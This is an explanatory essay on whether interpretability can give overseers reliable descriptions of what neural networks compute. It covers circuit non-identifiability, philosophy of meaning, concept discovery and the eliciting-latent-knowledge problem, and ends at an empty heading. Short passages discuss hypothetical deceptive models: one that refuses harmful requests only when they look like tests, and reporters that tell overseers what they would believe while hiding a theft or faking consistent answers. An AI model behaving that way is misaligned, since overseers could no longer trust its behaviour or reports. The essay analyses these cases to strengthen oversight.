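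Teaching a network several tasks at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of logic gates rose from one to four, presumably because a network that has to fit more tasks into the same neurons has less room for redundancy. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so this is some reason to hope that they allow fewer explanations per behaviour than the XOR network suggests. However, the team found no significant further decline between four gates and six.

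They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images from the MNIST dataset. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons. They couldn't list every circuit in the whole network, but the narrow final part alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Each valid circuit in the first part, if there are any, can be continued in all 3,209 ways. Using images and a larger network therefore doesn't automatically remove the problem, though the part the team could search was about as small as the XOR network.

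### Maps that can fit anything

In these experiments each variable had to sit in particular neurons. Most researchers allow more freedom, because networks often spread information over many neurons. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that one can then match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, with perfect agreement under interchange interventions. The proof needs five assumptions:

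- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give every variable its own neuron and leave one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Different inputs produce different activations, so each activation identifies its input. A map of unlimited complexity can contain a table that matches every activation to its input. It can therefore look up the input, compute $L$, and write $L$ into one coordinate while keeping the rest of the information in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into an activation, and it can choose one that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption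 guarantees that such an activation exists. In effect, the map runs the algorithm, and the network only supplies the activations that identify the inputs and produces the outputs.

Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited amount of data, so they also trained flexible maps using small reversible neural networks. On the matching-pairs task, these maps reached an IIA of over 80% even when the network under study had random weights. But IIA stayed around 50% for one candidate algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. They suspect that their maps were too small for it.

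They found the same pattern in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. They used a standard test called indirect object identification, in which a model given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million weights learned the task, yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

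Restricting the map to linear functions removes most of this freedom. The linear maps they used can rotate or reflect the activations before picking out coordinates, but they can't contain a table. The largest Pythia model began to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps. Its IIA under a linear map roughly followed its accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training, whereas its IIA under the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. A high IIA under a linear map is therefore some evidence of what the network has learned.

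Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not always hold. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and days of the week on a circle. They lean towards linear maps because the results track the model's accuracy, but admit that they cannot formally justify this. Even the linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's accuracy, so some of the performance may have come from the map. Linearity also doesn't make explanations unique, since Méloux and colleagues allowed no rotation and still found 159 mappings.

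One way to detect maps that do too much of the computation themselves is to test them on unfamiliar material. In the name task, the flexible maps failed when tested on names that were not used to train them.

The other control is to run the same method on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" using standard statistics. The paper trained linear probes to detect whether film reviews were positive from the activations of the language model BERT, and repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. If $k$ of the random copies do at least as well as the real model, the p-value is

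$$\frac{1+k}{101}$$

The real model beat guessing at every layer but was not statistically distinguishable from the random copies at any layer. A control like this would expose a map that fits everything, but it would not help choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network and fail on random ones.

### How interventions can restore uniqueness

A network with two copies of its input, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, shows what better experiments can do. Nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy the input $X$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A circuit can contain neither node, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both. We test a circuit by setting the nodes outside it to 0.

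If the experimenter only varies the input, three of the circuits always match the network's output. The experimenter can also force a single node to 1. Forcing $A$ to 1 makes the network output 1 for every input. The circuit that contains only $B$ does not include $A$, so it still outputs $X$ and is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. The table gives the probability of error in each case.

| Circuit | No intervention | $A$ forced to 1 | $B$ forced to 1 |
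|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ alone | 0 | 0 | $1-p$ |
| $B$ alone | 0 | $1-p$ | 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both nodes remains. A preference for small circuits would have ruled out this one and kept the other two. Forcing $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 is the same as copying $A$ from a run with input 1, so these are interchange interventions.

When at least one candidate fits perfectly, adding experiments never increases the number of perfect explanations. This is encouraging, because researchers can intervene on a network however they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But the example is easy because it has only two nodes and the location of the redundancy is known. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

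All 159 mappings for the XOR network had an IIA of 1, so interchange interventions did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest this is partly because IIA is an incomplete version of causal abstraction. The full theory requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including a causal reason for leaving any of them out, but IIA as people now use it does not. A stricter standard might leave fewer explanations, but it would be harder to meet in a language model, where most explanations cover only a small part of the network.

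### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so studies of larger models run a search method many times and compare the results. They usually measure overlap, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Their search methods estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average these estimates over a dataset, and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. To see how much the choice of prompts matters, they drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and repeated the search on each one. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, and two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72%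 of their connections. The overlap was higher for fresh prompts from the same generator (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799).

Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. The team tried seven configurations on a task that requires a Llama model to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Six of the resulting circuits were about equally accurate, each disagreeing with the model on about 20% of prompts, but the overlap with the most typical circuit was as low as 0.086. On the name task, all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because none of those seven was a good explanation, the differences between them are little evidence of whether the model has several correct ones.

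Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Non-identifiability means that several explanations would fit even with unlimited data, whereas an unstable result may come only from noise. They found a lot of noise. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size, and the fast approximation that researchers normally use often varied by more than the average.

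Two circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task in which the model should produce "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". They built one set of prompts from each of four token frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set with a natural mix. They ran three searches per set in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, so a reader could easily conclude that the models use a special mechanism for rare words.

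The evidence did not support this. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also helped on the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that internal states could be swapped between bands. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the rules. The tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences in which text positions or features a component uses. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

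*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same circuit-finding tool would file the same account. Using GPT-2 small and the name task, Mahale varied seven choices, including how to disable connections, how to score a circuit and how large it may be. Each option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where the behaviour is located in the model and how widely it is spread.

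Two of these analyses, picked at random, gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers. The median overlap between circuits was 4%. At the median size of 200 connections, two circuits with that overlap share about 15 connections, compared with about one for random circuits.

Much of this disagreement is about size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the search finds something real. But the layers it identifies still vary too much for an official document.

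The direct conflict is over whether the circuits are interchangeable. Mahale regards the finding by Makou and colleagues as the strongest objection to the study, because different circuits might only be different samples of one mechanism. Mahale answers with a functional comparison of the circuits, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

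Both findings could be right, because the two studies changed different things. Makou and colleagues kept the search method and the standard fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. Mahale also changed the standard, and there is little reason to expect a circuit of 10 connections that scores well on one metric to behave like one of 5,000 that scores well on another. Identifiability concerns a fixed standard, so the work of Makou and colleagues is more relevant to it. Mahale's work is relevant to what would happen if regulators relied on circuits without first agreeing on a standard. The studies also used different models and tasks, and Mahale's covers only one of each. Running the transfer tests from the copying study on Mahale's circuits, one size at a time, would show how much the findings actually conflict.

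### When several explanations are enough

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic position, which has a long history in the philosophy of science. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but predict the same motion, so physicists can launch a satellite without deciding between them. A similar argument has been made in interpretability research. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that swapping activations can trigger dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed people to predict and control the model.

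This works if every surviving explanation leads to the same decision. But an explanation that is good enough for prediction can fail when used for control. An overseer can always predict the two-copy network's output correctly from $A$ alone or $B$ alone, but switching off $A$ won't stop the network from outputting 1, because $B$ takes over. This also happens in language models. McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled components that seemed important and found that others compensated.

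Mahale proposes a similar rule for official documents. At a tolerance of 20%, for example, a claim may go on file if at least 80% of the defensible analyses produce it. The most common claim in Mahale's study reached 41.1%. A coarser claim is more likely to pass, so an overseer could ask for the most specific statement on which nearly all analyses agree. But even the coarsest statement for people affected by a decision reached only 72.9% in the study.

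Deception is a harder case. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests, and one explanation contains the variable "the request is harmful" while another contains "this looks like a test". If every harmful request in the data also looks like a test, both explanations may predict the refusals equally well, and swaps between those prompts may not separate them. But they give different predictions for a harmful request from an ordinary user, and what the model will do in that case is what the overseer most needs to know.

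Here the overseer only needs to know which variable the model uses, not a unique explanation of the whole model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that survives their tests instead of picking one. If the overseer had both explanations, it could write harmful requests that don't look like tests and see how the model responds. But someone has to think of the second explanation first, and the XOR network alone had more than 45,000 explanations.

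## Whether internal states have meanings that human language can express

Researchers label features and variables in human language. An overseer who decides that a model's refusals depend on the variable "the request is harmful" has found a pattern of activations and translated it into English. Interventions can show whether the pattern affects the output as the label implies, but they can't show that the label is the only correct one or that English has a good label for the pattern.

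Philosophers worried about the first problem long before language models existed, because it also arises with speakers of an unknown language. The second is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it.

### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" could refer to any of these, and pointing at the animal points at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but "is the same as" also needs translating, and the speaker's phrase might mean "belongs to the same animal as". The linguist can keep an odd translation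 of one word by adjusting the translations of others.

Quine concluded that no fact settles which things a word picks out, even if everyone agrees on when the sentences that contain it are true. This claim is called the inscrutability of reference. His indeterminacy of translation goes further, claiming that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still give conflicting English versions of the same sentence. Quine thought that speakers' dispositions are all there is for a translation to be right about, so the conflict would not be due to a lack of evidence.

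There is a precise version of the claim about reference. Let $f$ pair each object with a different one, for example with everything in the universe except that object. Now reinterpret the language so that a name for $a$ refers to $f(a)$, and a new predicate $P'$ replaces each predicate $P$, where

$$P'(f(a)) \iff P(a)$$

Every sentence keeps its truth value and every valid argument stays valid, so nothing the speakers say could reveal which interpretation is correct. Looking inside a neural network doesn't help either, because the function $f$ changes only what the internal states refer to and leaves every activation and intervention result the same.

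Most ambiguities that researchers meet in practice are less stubborn. UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a blog post about a small experiment, describes two networks that developed a code of their own. The first saw five objects, some of them selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and sent 12 numbers to the second, which had to work out which objects were selected. The pair reached 99.56% accuracy. A third network then tried to translate the messages into three-word rules. It gave the original rule 38.17% of the time, and a rule that selected the same objects 43.24% of the time. The gap comes from cases where two rules fit the same five objects. "Red" and "circle" may coincide in one set of objects, but other sets separate them, whereas rabbits never come apart from their undetached parts. (Most of the translator's failures had a duller cause, since only 61% of its outputs were well-formed rules.)

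Gareth Evans gave a strong reply to Quine in "Identity and Predication" (1975) by looking at how words combine. Suppose speakers accept "white gavagai" only when the whole animal is white. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", they should also accept the phrase for a brown rabbit with a white tail. The linguist could keep the translation "rabbit part" by reading "white" as "part of a white animal", but would have to reinterpret many other words in the same way, and "rabbit" explains the pattern more simply. Researchers can look for the same kind of evidence inside a network by checking how its representation of a colour combines with its representation of an animal.

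This reply doesn't rule out the wholesale reinterpretation by $f$, which preserves every combination. David Lewis later argued that some interpretations are better because they use more natural categories, and "rabbit" is a more natural category than "everything except a rabbit". The reinterpretation also applies equally well to English, so if it shows that an activation has no definite reference, it shows the same about the word an overseer would use to label it. An overseer also loses nothing in practice by picking the ordinary interpretation, because both interpretations predict the same behaviour. Quine's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a description of a network could be uniquely correct, but not to doubt that it could be as good as a description of a person.

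### Interpreting the whole system at once

Donald Davidson asked in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs and meanings with no prior knowledge of either. If the stranger says "Gavagai" when a hare runs past, the word may apply to both rabbits and hares, or it may apply only to rabbits and the stranger mistook the hare for one. The utterance depends on both meaning and belief, so an interpreter can't work out either without assuming something about the other. Davidson proposed the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things.

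Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour as evidence. In a 1974 reply, Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from the network's weights, activations, inputs and outputs, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis conceded that his task was not a real-life one, since nobody has such complete knowledge of a brain, but researchers come close to having it for a neural network.

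If Davidson's holism is right, no activation has a meaning by itself. "The request is harmful" is a good label only if it fits with the labels on the model's other states and with what the model does. A list of features labelled one at a time might therefore be wrong even if each label looked fine. The best reply is that some states seem to get their content more directly. Chalmers's example is neurons that represent edges because their firing correlated with edges in the environment where the animal evolved. We can see this without interpreting the rest of the brain. But he adds that correlation works well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, which depend more on how the system uses the state. Deception and permission are abstract concepts too, so holism is probably a problem for overseers.

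The principle of charity can also hide a model's strange beliefs, because an overseer who assumes that the model agrees with people may explain them away. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, limit this risk by assuming agreement only on settled questions, just as a linguist would begin with whether there are chairs in the room rather than with monetary policy. Once a method works on easy questions, researchers can use it to look for systematic errors elsewhere. Lewis preferred to assume that the subject makes the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is hard to apply, even though it seems well suited to a model with a known training set. It is difficult to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

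### Meaning outside the network

Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) argues that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, a view called externalism. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before modern chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have been in the same internal state when they said "water", but the first was talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ.

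Externalism implies that nobody can determine the full meaning of an activation from the network alone. Two models could have identical weights because they were trained on identical texts, one set from Earth and the other from Twin Earth. On this view, their activations could still differ in meaning, because the same words can refer to different things on the two planets.

One good reply is to give the interpreter the missing facts, such as where the training data came from. The other is to ask only for what philosophers call narrow content, which depends on internal states alone. Chalmers argues that mental states have both narrow content and content that depends on the environment, and that an interpreter could usually write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" without losing much. Narrow content should be enough to predict behaviour, since identical networks with identical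 inputs give identical output probabilities.

Facts missing from the activations can still matter to an overseer. If a model receives exactly the same input in a realistic simulation and on a real company's server, its activations will be the same, but "I am deleting the customer's files" will be true only on the server. The overseer can't tell from the activations which situation the model is in, though it may already know because it set up the simulation.

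Some philosophers doubt that the parts of a network stand for anything in particular. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) accepts that a network as a whole represents its subject, since its inputs and outputs stand for real quantities. But he finds no good reason to believe that individual units or layers represent individual aspects of that subject. He compares networks to lattice gas models, which simulate fluids on a grid in discrete time steps. These models reproduce large-scale flow quite well, but it would be a mistake to treat the grid as part of the fluid.

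Some parts of a network may not represent anything people can name, but in at least one case researchers have found parts that do. Chalmers describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers used probes to identify from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they edited the activations to turn a black tile on square e4 into a white one, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board.

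### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even a perfect list of the concepts active in a model would not show how the model combines them. Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An overseer needs to know the whole proposition, and also the model's attitude to it, because predicting that a war will start is very different from having the war as a goal. Chalmers calls the attempt to find both "propositional interpretability".

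Chalmers's long-term target is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. A full log could be infinite, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless similar statements. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at a given moment, or the most significant ones. For neural networks, he places active attitudes in the activations and dormant ones in the weights.

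Existing methods cover a small part of this. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe for names, one for countries, and another to detect which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations. The method handles combinations that nobody listed in advance, but only within a few types of fact chosen by the researchers. It also detects beliefs rather than goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals, since training a goal probe would require examples in which the goals are already known. Without goals, a log of beliefs would be of limited use for finding deception.

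Nor is it obvious when an internal state counts as a belief. Chalmers avoids part of the dispute with a broader notion that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. Herrmann and Levinstein set a higher bar for language models, with four standards that a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, the states that a probe reads as "true" mostly go with true sentences.
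- Coherence: the readings obey logic and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the states works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the states when it chooses its output.

Probes have failed some of these tests. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a sentence, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Testing for coherence doesn't solve this by itself, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

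Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief by pushing that state towards "false" and checking whether the model's advice gets worse. If a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after someone alters its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", it was probably using that state as a belief. Broader tests are difficult because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. A model whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them both do better with accurate beliefs, but they use those beliefs differently.

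Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets the standards. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction for "true" can differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge that uniformity is partly a standard of convenience. A model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would fail it but could still be well informed.

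### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Describing a model's internal states in human language assumes that people have the concepts the model uses. A model that plays or predicts better than any person may use concepts that nobody has thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

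They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so for each position the team could compare the line it chose with worse lines it had considered. They assumed that a concept explains the choice and corresponds to a direction $v$ in the activations. If $z_t^+$ is the activation at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same step of a worse line, they solved

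$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line throughout. Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, makes most entries zero. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the team filtered them twice. First, they kept only concepts that AlphaZero could teach to an earlier version of itself through example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they checked for novelty using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games, which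 removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700, which is close to the top of the sport. Each first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those positions, without any explanation in words, and tried new positions for the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Together, they solved 13 of 52 positions before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 new positions afterward.

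This is encouraging but weak evidence that the players learned new concepts. The fourth player's gain was only one position. The second test used different positions, which may have been easier. Moves counted as correct if they agreed with AlphaZero's, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may have just picked up its general style. The earlier version of AlphaZero did improve somewhat on random positions after studying positions for a single concept.

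In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated, because the weakened pawn structure would later make a queen sacrifice work. A grandmaster who had missed this plan called it "clever" and explained it in ordinary chess terms. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position, since it never learned human rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. If they are right, much of what was new to the grandmasters was a way of combining ideas they already had words for.

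The study can't show how common incomprehensible concepts are, because it presented grandmasters only with concepts that an earlier copy of AlphaZero could learn.

### Coining new words

People can also add words to a human language. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and models divide the world into different concepts and that both need new words. They say a good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. To teach one to a model, they add a token to its vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents that token. Their demonstrations include a word that controls the length of the model's answers and another that makes them more varied.

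Both words express human concepts, so these demonstrations went in the easier direction. A follow-up with Oyvind Tafjord, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), came closer to the harder one. The team taught models new words for properties such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked the models to define the words in plain English. They tested a definition by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions that passed contained "machine-only synonyms", the team's term for words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model. An overseer who relied on the everyday meaning of these synonyms would have misunderstood the model.

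Nobody has yet used this method to teach people a concept that started out in a language model. The chess study suggests that examples might work better than definitions for teaching such concepts, at least to experts.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

If different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, models may have few concepts that people could not recognize. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this convergence. A litre of air contains over $10^{22}$ molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, summarize almost everything about it that matters from across the room. Any system that predicts the world with limited resources would benefit from using the same summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the idea in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) and criticized the gap between its broad claims and the theorems behind them,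 which concern idealized cases. The argument is also most convincing for physical things. It is less clear that every learner must arrive at concepts such as "rudeness" or "consent".

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed a related idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each item $i$, they found the $k$ items whose activations were most similar in model A, written $N_A(i)$, did the same in model B, and measured the overlap:

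$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. The best alignment score was about 0.16, which with $k = 10$ means that fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours were shared on average. Chance alone would give about 0.01 for the roughly one thousand items tested. Huh and colleagues left open whether such a score reflects strong agreement with a lot of noise or mostly disagreement.

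Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but different models still agreed on which items are close neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), by Koepke and colleagues, reports that alignment falls substantially when the comparison covers millions of items instead of about a thousand, and that the remaining alignment reflects broad categories rather than fine distinctions. Two models might both place dogs near wolves and still differ in ways that matter to an overseer.

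Networks can also agree with one another on patterns that people don't recognize. In a 2019 experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to images so that a network misclassified them, for example taking a dog for a cat. They then labelled each image with the wrong class and trained a new network on them. The training set looked full of mistakes to a person, but the new network did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The invisible patterns were therefore real clues to what the images showed, and different networks could learn them. People can describe how to produce such a pattern, but they have no concept that corresponds to it.

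### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish machine concepts that people don't yet have from "alien concepts", which people could never understand however good the explanation. The patterns in the image experiment are clearly concepts that people don't yet have, but nobody knows whether people could ever understand them. The Fourier method that a small transformer used for modular addition also looked strange at first, but it was mathematics that people already knew.

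The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts don't prevent people from understanding a model. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the model's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version holds that they can understand most of it. The principle's proposers regard the weak version as essential to mechanistic interpretability, and suggest that researchers should reconsider their direction if someone refutes it. They offer no argument that either version is true.

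Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, but it doesn't follow by analogy that any mind above a certain level can understand any other of the same class, because simulating a system isn't the same as understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every multiplication in Llama 3 8B by hand and still have no idea what the numbers represent.

The conjecture is also hard to test as it stands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to later work to define which systems it covers and what counts as "most" of a model's behaviour. Failing to teach someone a concept would not show that it is alien, since better examples might succeed. Successful teaching is more informative, and the grandmasters' results give some support to the weak version in chess. But chess has fixed rules and centuries of human theory, and its best players can spend hours on a single position. An overseer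 would have far less time for each of the millions of features in a language model.

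## Checking a description when the overseer resembles the model

People cannot read millions of features unaided, so an overseer would probably include models similar to the one being examined. The similarity could help, since such models may already have the concepts needed to interpret the activations. It could also lead the overseer to approve a wrong description because the overseer makes the same mistake.

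A more basic problem, even for a very able overseer, is that training a model to describe what it knows requires correct answers, and people can only supply answers they can check.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem with a story about a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and other machinery. An AI system runs the vault. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the cameras will record if the system carries them out. The system searches through many action sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people.

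Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Suppose one ends with a thief replacing the diamond with a perfect fake, so the predicted video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably had to infer that a fake would be on the pedestal, so its activations should contain the information that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the network to output such information.

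The obvious method is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

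The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still in the room?" in three cases where a thief has taken it.

| What happens | Person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| The theft is visible, but the person overlooks it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |

Training compares the reporter's answers with the person's. If the training data contain only cases like the first, both reporters get every answer right, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. If the data accidentally include a few cases like the second, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the person's mistakes. Nobody can correctly label cases like the third, which are the ones that matter.

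Christiano and colleagues rely on clear cases rather than a formal definition of what a network "knows". In these cases, some feature of the computation tracks a fact about the world, and the network predicts better because of it.

### Three fixes and their counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center's report treats the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it fails. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because the method is meant to work however the predictor works internally.

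One proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. This should favour the direct translator, which needs only a sort of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, over the human simulator, which must contain a model of how people reason. The breaker replies that the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, defining "diamond" or "person" in its terms could take more space than a model of human reasoning, which stays the same size however large the predictor becomes.

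Another proposal is to look for inconsistencies across cases. If two robberies were nearly identical but only one left a clue on camera, a human simulator would report a theft only in the one with the clue, which should make people suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give sets of answers that pass whatever checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. With a large enough predictor, this strategy might also take less computation than honest translation. They call this argument far from watertight, and it is the least convincing of the three counterexamples, since keeping a false story consistent across a huge number of questions could be very hard.

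The third proposal gives people stronger assistants. These AI systems would teach them whatever physics or computer security they need to label harder cases, which a reporter that simulates an unaided person would get wrong. The counterexample assumes that the assistants are honest, but that training a network to predict something takes less compute than training one to explain it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than a system that could also teach biologists why each protein folds as it does. If the predictor and the assistants were trained with similar amounts of compute, the predictor would use information that the assistants could not explain, and the reporter could simulate a person with assistants instead.

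In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### Theorems and small experiments since 2021

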